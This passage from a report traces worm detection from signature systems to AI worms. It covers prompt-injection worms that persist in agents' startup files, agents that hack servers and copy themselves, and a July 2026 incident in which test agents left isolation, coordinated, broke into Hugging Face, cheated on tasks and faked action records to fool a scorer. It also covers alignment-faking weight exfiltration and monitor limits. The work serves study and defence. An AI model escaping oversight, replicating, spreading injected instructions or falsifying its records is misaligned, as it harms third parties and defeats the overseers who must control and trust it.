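Singh and colleagues ran a system called EarlyBird for eight months on part of a University of California, San Diego, network with about 5,000 machines. It looked for strings that recurred in traffic from at least 30 sources to at least 30 destinations. EarlyBird produced signatures for every worm the team knew to be active there. It found Blaster, MyDoom and Kibuv.B hours or days before anyone published signatures for them.

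EarlyBird needed up to five seconds to find Slammer's signature, less time than the worm took to double its infections. But its developers measured this on leftover Slammer traffic, long after the outbreak. At the start of an outbreak, the system would have waited longer for 30 infected machines to contact its network. Lowering the threshold to two sources and two destinations cut the time to one second, but produced about 100 times as many signatures, most of them probably for harmless traffic. Spam, standard email headers and popular BitTorrent downloads also looked like worms, so the developers had to keep a list of exceptions.

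Kim and Karp (2004), in *Autograph*, first picked out traffic from machines that were scanning for targets, then searched it for shared content. They simulated a worm like Code Red and measured how long a monitor took to collect five copies:

| Monitors | Time to collect five copies | Vulnerable machines infected by then |
|---|---|---|
| One typical site | More than 150 minutes | Over 25% |
| 63 sites, counting the first to succeed | About 66 minutes | Under 1% |
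| 63 sites that share the addresses of scanning machines | About 25 minutes | Under 1% |

When Kim and Karp added real background traffic, Autograph at its best settings produced a signature before the worm had reached 2% of machines, and produced none that matched harmless traffic. However, Autograph examined only TCP traffic, so it would have missed Slammer. It would also have missed a worm that worked from a list of targets instead of scanning for them.

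Both systems needed a fairly long string that never changed. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song called it "pure serendipity" that worm authors had not yet made their worms polymorphic, since the tools to do so were freely available. They argued that signatures could still work against polymorphic worms. A worm can vary less than a virus because it has to exploit a flaw in someone else's software, which usually requires sending certain fixed bytes. They studied more than 15 flaws and found such bytes in nearly all of them. Each fixed sequence was too short to use alone, so Polygraph combined several.

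Polygraph tested its signatures on an attack against the Apache web server, with everything that could vary filled with random values. The best single string wrongly matched 10 of about 125,000 ordinary web connections. A signature that required all the fixed pieces wrongly matched three, and one that also required them in the right order wrongly matched one. None of these signatures missed a copy of the worm, and Polygraph needed three copies to learn them.

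Polygraph was vulnerable because it learned from examples that the worm's author supplied. A year later, *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song) showed that a worm could include irrelevant strings in its early copies. Polygraph would learn to require those strings and would miss later copies that left them out. A worm that Polygraph could otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach 33% this way. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) then proved that, under common assumptions, any system that learns by extracting patterns must make a minimum number of mistakes against such an opponent.

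A network monitor also cannot find patterns in encrypted traffic, because it cannot read the contents. Singh and colleagues considered this a fundamental limit of their approach.

A signature can also describe the flaw instead of the worm. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, worked on signatures that match every way of exploiting a given flaw, including by metamorphic code. For Slammer, Singh and colleagues suggested matching any packet longer than 100 bytes sent to UDP port 1434. Administrators could have installed such a rule at any time in the six months between the patch and the outbreak. But such signatures work only for flaws that defenders already know about.

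### Watching behaviour

Defenders can also watch what a program does instead of what it looks like. Monitors on unused addresses pick up random scanning. Honeypots, which are decoy machines that nobody has a reason to contact, reveal an intrusion when they start making connections of their own. Chen and Heidemann (2004), in *Detecting Early Worm Propagation through Packet Matching*, compared the ports in a network's incoming and outgoing connections, because a worm that enters a machine through one service often attacks the same service on other machines.

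Monitoring inside an organisation can catch worms that barely scan the internet. NotPetya, for example, spread using stolen administrator passwords. An administrator's account that suddenly logs in to dozens of machines from a receptionist's computer is suspicious, whatever program is responsible.

Detecting malware by its behaviour is difficult because legitimate programs do similar things. Administrators' tools log in to many machines, and backup software copies large numbers of files. Cohen's example was a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which counts as a virus under his definition. He concluded that perfect detection by behaviour was impossible too. Evans is more optimistic about monitors that block harmful actions as a program runs, and sees no theoretical reason they could not be perfect. But someone would first have to define harmful actions precisely enough that the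 monitor doesn't block useful ones, which is the same problem Cohen had identified.

False alarms are especially costly because attacks are rare. Let b be the share of events that are malicious, t the share of those that a detector catches, and f the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of alarms that are real = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a network carries 10 million connections a day, 100 of them from a worm, and the detector catches all 100. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, staff receive about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of all alarms are real. With Polygraph's best false-alarm rate, 0.0008%, they would receive about 80 false alarms, and more than half of the total would be real. Behavioural detectors can recognise attacks that no signature covers, but they need a very low false-alarm rate before they can safely disconnect machines automatically.

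Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms. An attacker could stay below the threshold, as with Williamson's connection throttle, but only by making the worm spread slowly.

### Malware that calls a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware the group had found that used language models while running. One example, PROMPTFLUX, was a Windows script that requested new code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid antivirus software. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but it was unfinished and could not yet break into a machine or network. In at least one version, the malware's developer had switched off the function that updated the script.

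Even a complete rewrite had to keep some things, including the key that gave PROMPTFLUX access to Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite. Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, for code that contacted Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Google then disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, had already used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. The malware queried an open-weight model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for commands to collect documents and system information, and then ran them. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Another program, QUIETVAULT, was also in use. It stole login credentials and used AI tools already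 installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

Reports from 2026 describe malware that acts more independently, but with less evidence that anyone has used it. In September, Cisco's Talos security team identified ClosedQuorum, Windows malware that uses language models to choose its actions. It consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each step and can continue if one is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). A single AI company therefore could not stop it by cutting off access, whereas Google could do so with PROMPTFLUX. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reported no confirmation that anyone had used ClosedQuorum in an attack. Talos also released CAIRN, an open-source framework for finding malware that uses AI, according to *Researchers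 uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026).

A confirmed intrusion on 3 June involved a simpler use of AI. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script that mapped the organisation's accounts and computers. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that antivirus programs had no signature for the script because it was a one-off. The script showed some signs of AI authorship, such as excessive colours and a title ending in "FULLY FIXED", but many legitimate administrators now also use AI to write scripts. The rest of the intrusion followed a familiar pattern that behavioural tools could detect.

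McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, likewise reported that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code. McBroom works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells behavioural detection tools. The finding is plausible for new code that behaves like known malware, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that also changes its behaviour.

### Changing the attack as well as the code

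A metamorphic worm can rewrite every one of its own instructions, but patching the flaws its author chose to exploit still stops every version. Guan and colleagues call such fixed attacks "encoded logic". An AI worm uses "generated logic", and its model can also revise the attack on a machine if the first attempt fails.

| Type of worm | What changes between copies | What defenders can still use |
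|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | A signature of its code |
| Polymorphic | The encrypted body and the decryption routine | The decrypted body, or a signature of the flaw |
| Metamorphic | All of the code | A signature of the flaw, or behaviour |
| AI worm that composes its attacks | The code and the way in | Mainly behaviour |

Polygraph's argument still holds for each attack, since an exploit usually has to contain some fixed bytes. But an AI worm may exploit a different flaw on the next machine, or log in with a stolen password instead. A system that learns signatures from repeated examples may then have too few similar attacks to produce one.

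Scanning is also a less reliable clue. Singh and colleagues noted that email worms escape scan detectors because they take their targets from the victim's address book. An AI worm could similarly target machines that its current host already contacts.

It would still have to reach those machines, gain control of them, and either run a language model or contact one elsewhere. These activities can leave traces. Guan and colleagues did not design their laboratory worm to hide them, but a criminal would probably design one that does.

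## AI worms in the laboratory, 2024 to 2026

Researchers began building AI worms in 2024. Some are pieces of text that one AI assistant passes to another. Others are agents that take over a computer, copy themselves onto it and look for the next one. A text worm can spread only where people have set up AI assistants that read messages from strangers, whereas an agent can attack any machine with a flaw it can exploit.

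### Messages that spread between AI assistants

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built the earliest text worm in 2024 and called it Morris II, after the worm of 1988. It was an email containing instructions for an AI email assistant. Language models take in instructions and other text together and often fail to tell them apart, so an assistant that read the email while preparing a reply could follow the instructions and copy them into the messages it sent.

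Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that Morris II ran only on simplified assistants and never gained lasting control of them. Their own worm, which they first called ClawWorm, attacked OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. When each agent starts up, it reads a set of files that tell it how to behave. An infected agent persuaded other agents to add the worm's instructions to their own files, so they followed the instructions after every restart and passed them on.

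The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five language models. They counted a trial as a success only if the instructions got into the startup files, ran after a restart, and went out again to another agent. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The success rate was 82% when the instructions arrived in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 55% when they arrived in a direct message, and 51% when they arrived through a web page.

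Allowing up to three attempts per trial raised the worm's success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. Restarting a server removed Slammer, but none of the infected agents removed the worm's instructions over five restarts. Some agents refused to run the worm's harmful command but still passed the worm on. With Kimi-K2.5, the command ran in 48% of trials and the worm spread in 55%.

When the worm spread by direct message, each agent rephrased the instructions slightly, and they became vaguer as they travelled. In a test that stopped after five steps, chains of direct messages averaged 3.0 steps, compared with 4.8 for add-ons, which stayed identical. Rephrasing makes a worm harder to recognise by its exact words, but in this case it also made the worm less infectious.

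Zhang and colleagues then estimated how far the worm could spread among 40,000 agents. If each agent deals with five others per round, an infected agent running MiniMax-M2.5 infects 4.2 others in the first round, and one running Kimi-K2.5 infects 2.0. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents every round, between 37% and 58% of agents would be infected at any time. This estimate is the weakest part of the study because it assumes the number of contacts and treats all agents as equally connected. The test agents ran on a single computer and exchanged messages through a simulated channel.

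OpenClaw already had a setting that confined each agent to a sandbox, which stopped the worm completely. None of the public configurations the researchers examined enabled the controls needed to stop it.

### Early tests of self-copying

An agent that spreads between computers has to break into a new machine, move its files across and get the copy running. The last two steps are difficult because a language model can take up more than 100 gigabytes and needs suitable hardware and a good deal of supporting software.

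*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided self-replication into 201 tasks, which covered obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up copies on new computers, and keeping access to those computers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the tests, found that none of seven leading models could do every part. The models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. The institute added that a model that could do each task separately might still fail to combine them.

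Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested whether AI systems could make whole copies of themselves, in studies published in December 2024 and March 2025. In the second study, 11 of 32 systems made a separate, running copy of themselves without instructions on how to do it. Some of the 11 used models with only 14 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on a good desktop computer. But the systems already had access to the place where they put the copy, so they did not have to break in.

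### Palisade's chain of servers

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the step of breaking into a server. In May 2026 they published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which describes tests in which an agent had to find a flaw in a web application, take control of the server behind it, and install a language model there along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

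| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
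| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight and can be downloaded and run by anyone, copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their results measure how well they could break in and install another model, an ability a worm's author would still need.

Refusals make a large difference to the success rate. Across all runs, including refusals, GPT-5.4 succeeded 15% of the time and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 7%. But whether a model refused depended partly on how the researchers described the task, and the owner of an open-weight model can remove its safety training.

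Most failures came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but produced only six working copies. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, produced 29 working copies in 36 runs. The test predates stronger models such as OpenAI's Astra, so the table probably understates what the best models can do now.

The researchers say Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4 because both reached 33%. But there were few runs, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 22–47% for Qwen and 20–50% for GPT. The two models also used different software. Qwen handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory, while GPT did everything in one session.

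In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one set of instructions at the start and then did not intervene. It broke into each of the next three servers through a different flaw, installed a copy of itself and set that copy to attack the next target. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per server.

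If every copy made another at that pace, the number of copies would double about as fast as the Morris worm's did, but not all of them would succeed. With a 33% success rate per server, a chain of three would work about one time in 27 if each copy had a single try. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, where the flaws were different.

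Air and colleagues made the targets easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the application stored a login for the server itself, which real applications rarely do. The researchers also named the target in the agent's instructions. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find servers that it could break into and that had a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle to such a worm today.

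### A worm on a simulated company network

In June, Guan and colleagues released their worm on a larger and more varied network. They built a virtual company with 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and connected devices, and planted at least one flaw in each. The flaws included well-known software bugs, such as the one WannaCry used, and mistakes in setting up or using a system, such as leaving a factory password unchanged. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm, gave it no information about the network's layout or flaws, and left it alone for seven days.

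On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took over 23.1 machines (70% of the network), and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share taken over as 73.8%, which seems to be a percentage of the flaws identified, not of the machines. Copies made further copies for an average of five generations, and seven at most.

The worm used one open-weight model from 2025, which fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most machines in the network had no GPU, so copies on those machines sent their prompts to a copy on a machine that had one. This let the worm spread to devices far too weak to run a language model. Because the worm ran the model on infected machines, it had no central server for defenders to shut down and no account for an AI company to close.

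Earlier evaluators had judged models of this size too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues got better results from their model by surrounding it with software that divided an attack into stages, tracked what had failed, looked up reference material and handled the routine parts of installing a copy. They argue that testing a model without such software underestimates what an attacker could do with it.

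The worm took over its target in only 44% of attempts, and errors in the attack code that the model wrote caused two-thirds of the failures. Once it controlled a machine, it installed a working copy 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 39% for a complete attack, close to the 37% estimate in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark thought the rate was worryingly high but still low enough to make the worm a useful test for future models.

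A worm can spread despite failed attempts because its copies keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one would succeed 77% of the time in three attempts and 92% of the time in five. The actual gain was smaller because some machines resisted every attempt all week, but repetition still allowed an unreliable model to take over most of the network.

The researchers also set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm looked up published information about these flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, it needed only one document, which contained public instructions for exploiting them. The test shows that a worm can quickly adopt new attacks that others have published, not that it can discover flaws itself. Such a worm is still a serious problem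 when owners take weeks to install a patch.

The worm was far slower than Slammer, which had spread across the world in minutes. It took about five days to reach half of the network's 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. That is about four doublings from a single machine, or one every 30 hours on average, although growth was at first closer to linear than to the usual exponential.

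The worm might have taken even longer than five days if it had needed to run its own language model. The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so they supplied the model from a shared pool in order to run several experiments at once. As a result, the worm did not have to set up a model during the main experiments or wait for one overloaded machine to process every copy's requests. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the machines, it set up the model and a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

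The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack or to get past a machine's security controls, though nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers had expected that it could reach any safeguard inside the virtual machines, so they put their controls in the system underneath. They blocked all outgoing traffic by default and simulated internet access with stored files. Because they could not rely on the worm's own logs, they checked separately which machines it had taken over.

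Guan and colleagues have not published the worm's code or named the model, and they plan to give access only to vetted researchers. In 1988, the MIT team made a similar choice with its reconstructed copy of the Morris worm. Zhang's team and Palisade both published code from their experiments.

### Household devices

Few household devices have anything like an 80-gigabyte GPU. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an AI worm could run on them anyway. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and reported several separate experiments in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

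One experiment tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on eight of nine types of device. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the devices ranged from a small hobbyist computer to a PC with a powerful graphics card. A conventional worm's author would have to prepare for each type in advance.

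Another study tested whether weak devices could run a larger model together. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided among them a 26-billion-parameter model that was too large for any one box's memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,000 words an hour. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the test shows that the hardware can run the model, but not whether a worm could set it up.

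At that speed, the boxes would need more than two and a half days to attack each target if the worm made 300 calls to the model per target and each call produced 300 tokens. This fits the study's prediction that the number of infected devices would double within days.

The test that most resembled an actual worm used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. An agent starting on one of them had to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step.

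GLM-5.2 was too big for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. The copies could not have continued without that server. The devices also accepted connections without a login, which the researchers say makes the results an upper bound on what would happen outside the laboratory. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

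Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate and expect that worms carrying their own small model may become possible soon afterwards. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B had already copied itself in May, but onto servers with large GPUs. To meet the forecast, a model of that size would have to match GLM-5.2's result on the imitation devices. Even then, it would be unclear whether the model could get into devices that require a login.

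Small models can also improve between generations without retraining. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. Earlier worms could not learn from failed attempts in this way.

The study compares such a worm with Kimwolf, a botnet that controlled more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. If every 15 boxes ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies. 华尔街见闻 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 of the H100 chips used in data centres. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be about 52,000. Either way, two million hijacked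 devices would provide less computing power than a modest company can rent, so the worm's main advantage would be that nobody could switch them all off.

If the worm doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to two million in about nine weeks. Under the growth model, the outbreak would die out if owners cleaned or disconnected each infected device within 4.3 days on average. The long life of the Mozi botnet suggests that few owners of television boxes would act that quickly.

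### How far the settings favoured the attacker

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, was among the sharpest critics of the Anthropic study. He objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to support its headline. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from *The Register*, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

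Kurtzer is right that the test on imitation devices left out the break-in, though the missing login was already acknowledged in the study. Palisade and Guan's team had already shown that open-weight models can break into machines, but their models ran on much better hardware. None of these studies demonstrated the whole sequence on cheap devices, in which a small model breaks in, installs itself and continues without outside help. Small models can also fail at much easier jobs. When Saxton gave a 1-billion-parameter model control of three devices in his house, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

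The researchers told the agents to spread. That is a serious objection to applying the results to a runaway agent, which would have to start copying itself without being told to. It matters less for an AI worm, because a criminal would give the same instruction. Air and colleagues distinguish whether a model can copy itself from whether it would try, and say they measured only the first.

The evidence on whether models would try to replicate themselves is mixed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), cited by Air and colleagues, found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and came under pressure in their work. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful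 requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. Researchers had designed these situations to provoke the behaviour. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although the models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

Experts who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's work were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI escaping on its own (Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Palisade's paper covers both possibilities and describes more obstacles for the escaping AI. A leading commercial model would first have to obtain its own weights, then find enough specialised hardware to run them.

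Guan's network also made the attack easier because every machine had a usable flaw and could connect directly to every other, and none ran antivirus or intrusion-detection software. The researchers say they wanted to test whether the worm could work out an attack for each machine, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many strong ones or avoid detection. They add that most real attacks also rely on known flaws and careless settings. They concede that their undivided network was a worst case and that even basic divisions between its parts "would substantially limit the worm's reach".

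The worm's speed probably depends most on how many machines have a usable flaw. If only one in ten did, and the worm spent as long on each failed attack as on a successful one, it would spread about ten times more slowly, taking about 50 days instead of five to reach half of the vulnerable machines. Its hundreds of failed attacks would also give defenders many chances to notice it. A faster model would shorten that time, and a more capable one would fail less often.

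## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, shared their findings with one another and entered Hugging Face's systems. Unlike the laboratory worms, they had no instructions to do this, so the incident is better evidence about runaway agents. However, they did not copy themselves from machine to machine.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents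 ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had got them, so the break-in gained them nothing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
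| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the agents, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity knocks out the internal service that holds the message board |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the message board, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
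| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

### Early warnings and a rebuild

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company should have responded earlier. The best opportunity to do so was the alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

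A week later, the agents generated so much activity that the service failed. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used and revoked their credentials. A new copy of the service was running by 6 July, and tests resumed the next day.

The people leading this response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. They erased it only as a side effect of the rebuild. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 9 p.m. UTC on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 12:06 a.m.

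OpenAI's staff had blocked one flaw, but the agents found others. Deleting the messages did not change the model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents, and thinks this probably made the model more likely to try to communicate this way again.

### Hugging Face's response

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. By Monday they had done so on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services, according to an update in OpenAI's first public disclosure (2026).

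Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used a language model to sort through security alerts and discovered the attack from a combination of several signals. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. They found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on the site.

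Hugging Face also had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attackers had touched. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Anthropic later used in its tests of self-replication. The analysis took hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

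Most of the attacking agents had stopped before Hugging Face locked them out on Monday 13 July. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. OpenAI cannot have been trying to stop the attack, because it did not yet know about it.

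This was luck, and it helped only partly, because the remaining agents were still copying Hugging Face's private source code nearly 24 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. By then, OpenAI's agents had spent several days trying to get further into the company's own systems.

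At 12:03 p.m. UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 5:37 p.m. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. When they contacted Hugging Face to warn it, they learned that OpenAI was responsible for the attack there (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

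Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the two companies had compared evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier. That is a reason for companies to have a regular way to pass alerts to each other. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

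### Stopping the agents

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by revoking the agents' access, and OpenAI ended the wider incident by stopping the agents. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled the 311 storage areas that held their messages, and cut the test environment's outgoing connections.

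OpenAI then quarantined the model's weights so that nobody could start new agents from them. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more, little-used version from the same family. OpenAI had full control of its own computers but still took ten days from the alert to find this last version.

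These measures worked because the model ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the programs left on Hugging Face's servers needed the agents for further orders. Stopping the test runs therefore worked much like a kill switch, and OpenAI could use it without first finding a weakness in the agents. A developer would have no such switch for an AI worm that carried its own weights, like the one Guan and colleagues built.

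The number of agents also grew only when OpenAI launched more, but participation in the attack spread among them. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their task. Others refused and left. Blocking the message board early could have slowed this recruitment even if the agents had kept running.

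Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a key left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to rebuild the compromised cluster as well as stop the test runs.

### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some model training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company began moving risky tests into more isolated environments, with separate layers of network controls so that one failure would not let agents out. It also started to define who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

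Automated monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Under the new rules, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

On 27 June, staff confirmed that the agents were misusing the service but saw no need to stop them. The new rule makes a pause the default once an alert of sufficient severity is confirmed. A similar deadline on 19 July would have stopped the tests by about 1 p.m., even if staff had taken the full hour, and the agents did not read the 956 secrets until 2:43 p.m.

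OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

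The test still favors the monitors, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for later reviews, and the system may do better on this case than on a new one. An alarm one day before the breach would also have come about two days after the agents reached the internet. And an alarm helps only if someone acts on it, but nobody acted effectively in June.

The monitors depend on models continuing to write down their real intentions. According to Fortune, research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that chains of thought are not always accurate. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company designs its training to reduce the risk of models hiding their intentions.

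The agents' records of their actions were less reliable than their reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked the record of at least one action, mostly in small trials of the technique. The faked records were meant to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but investigators should not rely on records that an agent can alter.

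Better monitoring also takes more computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that an additional system, which examines a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, needs about 20% more. OpenAI has made this system mandatory for its most capable training runs.

### Outside criticism

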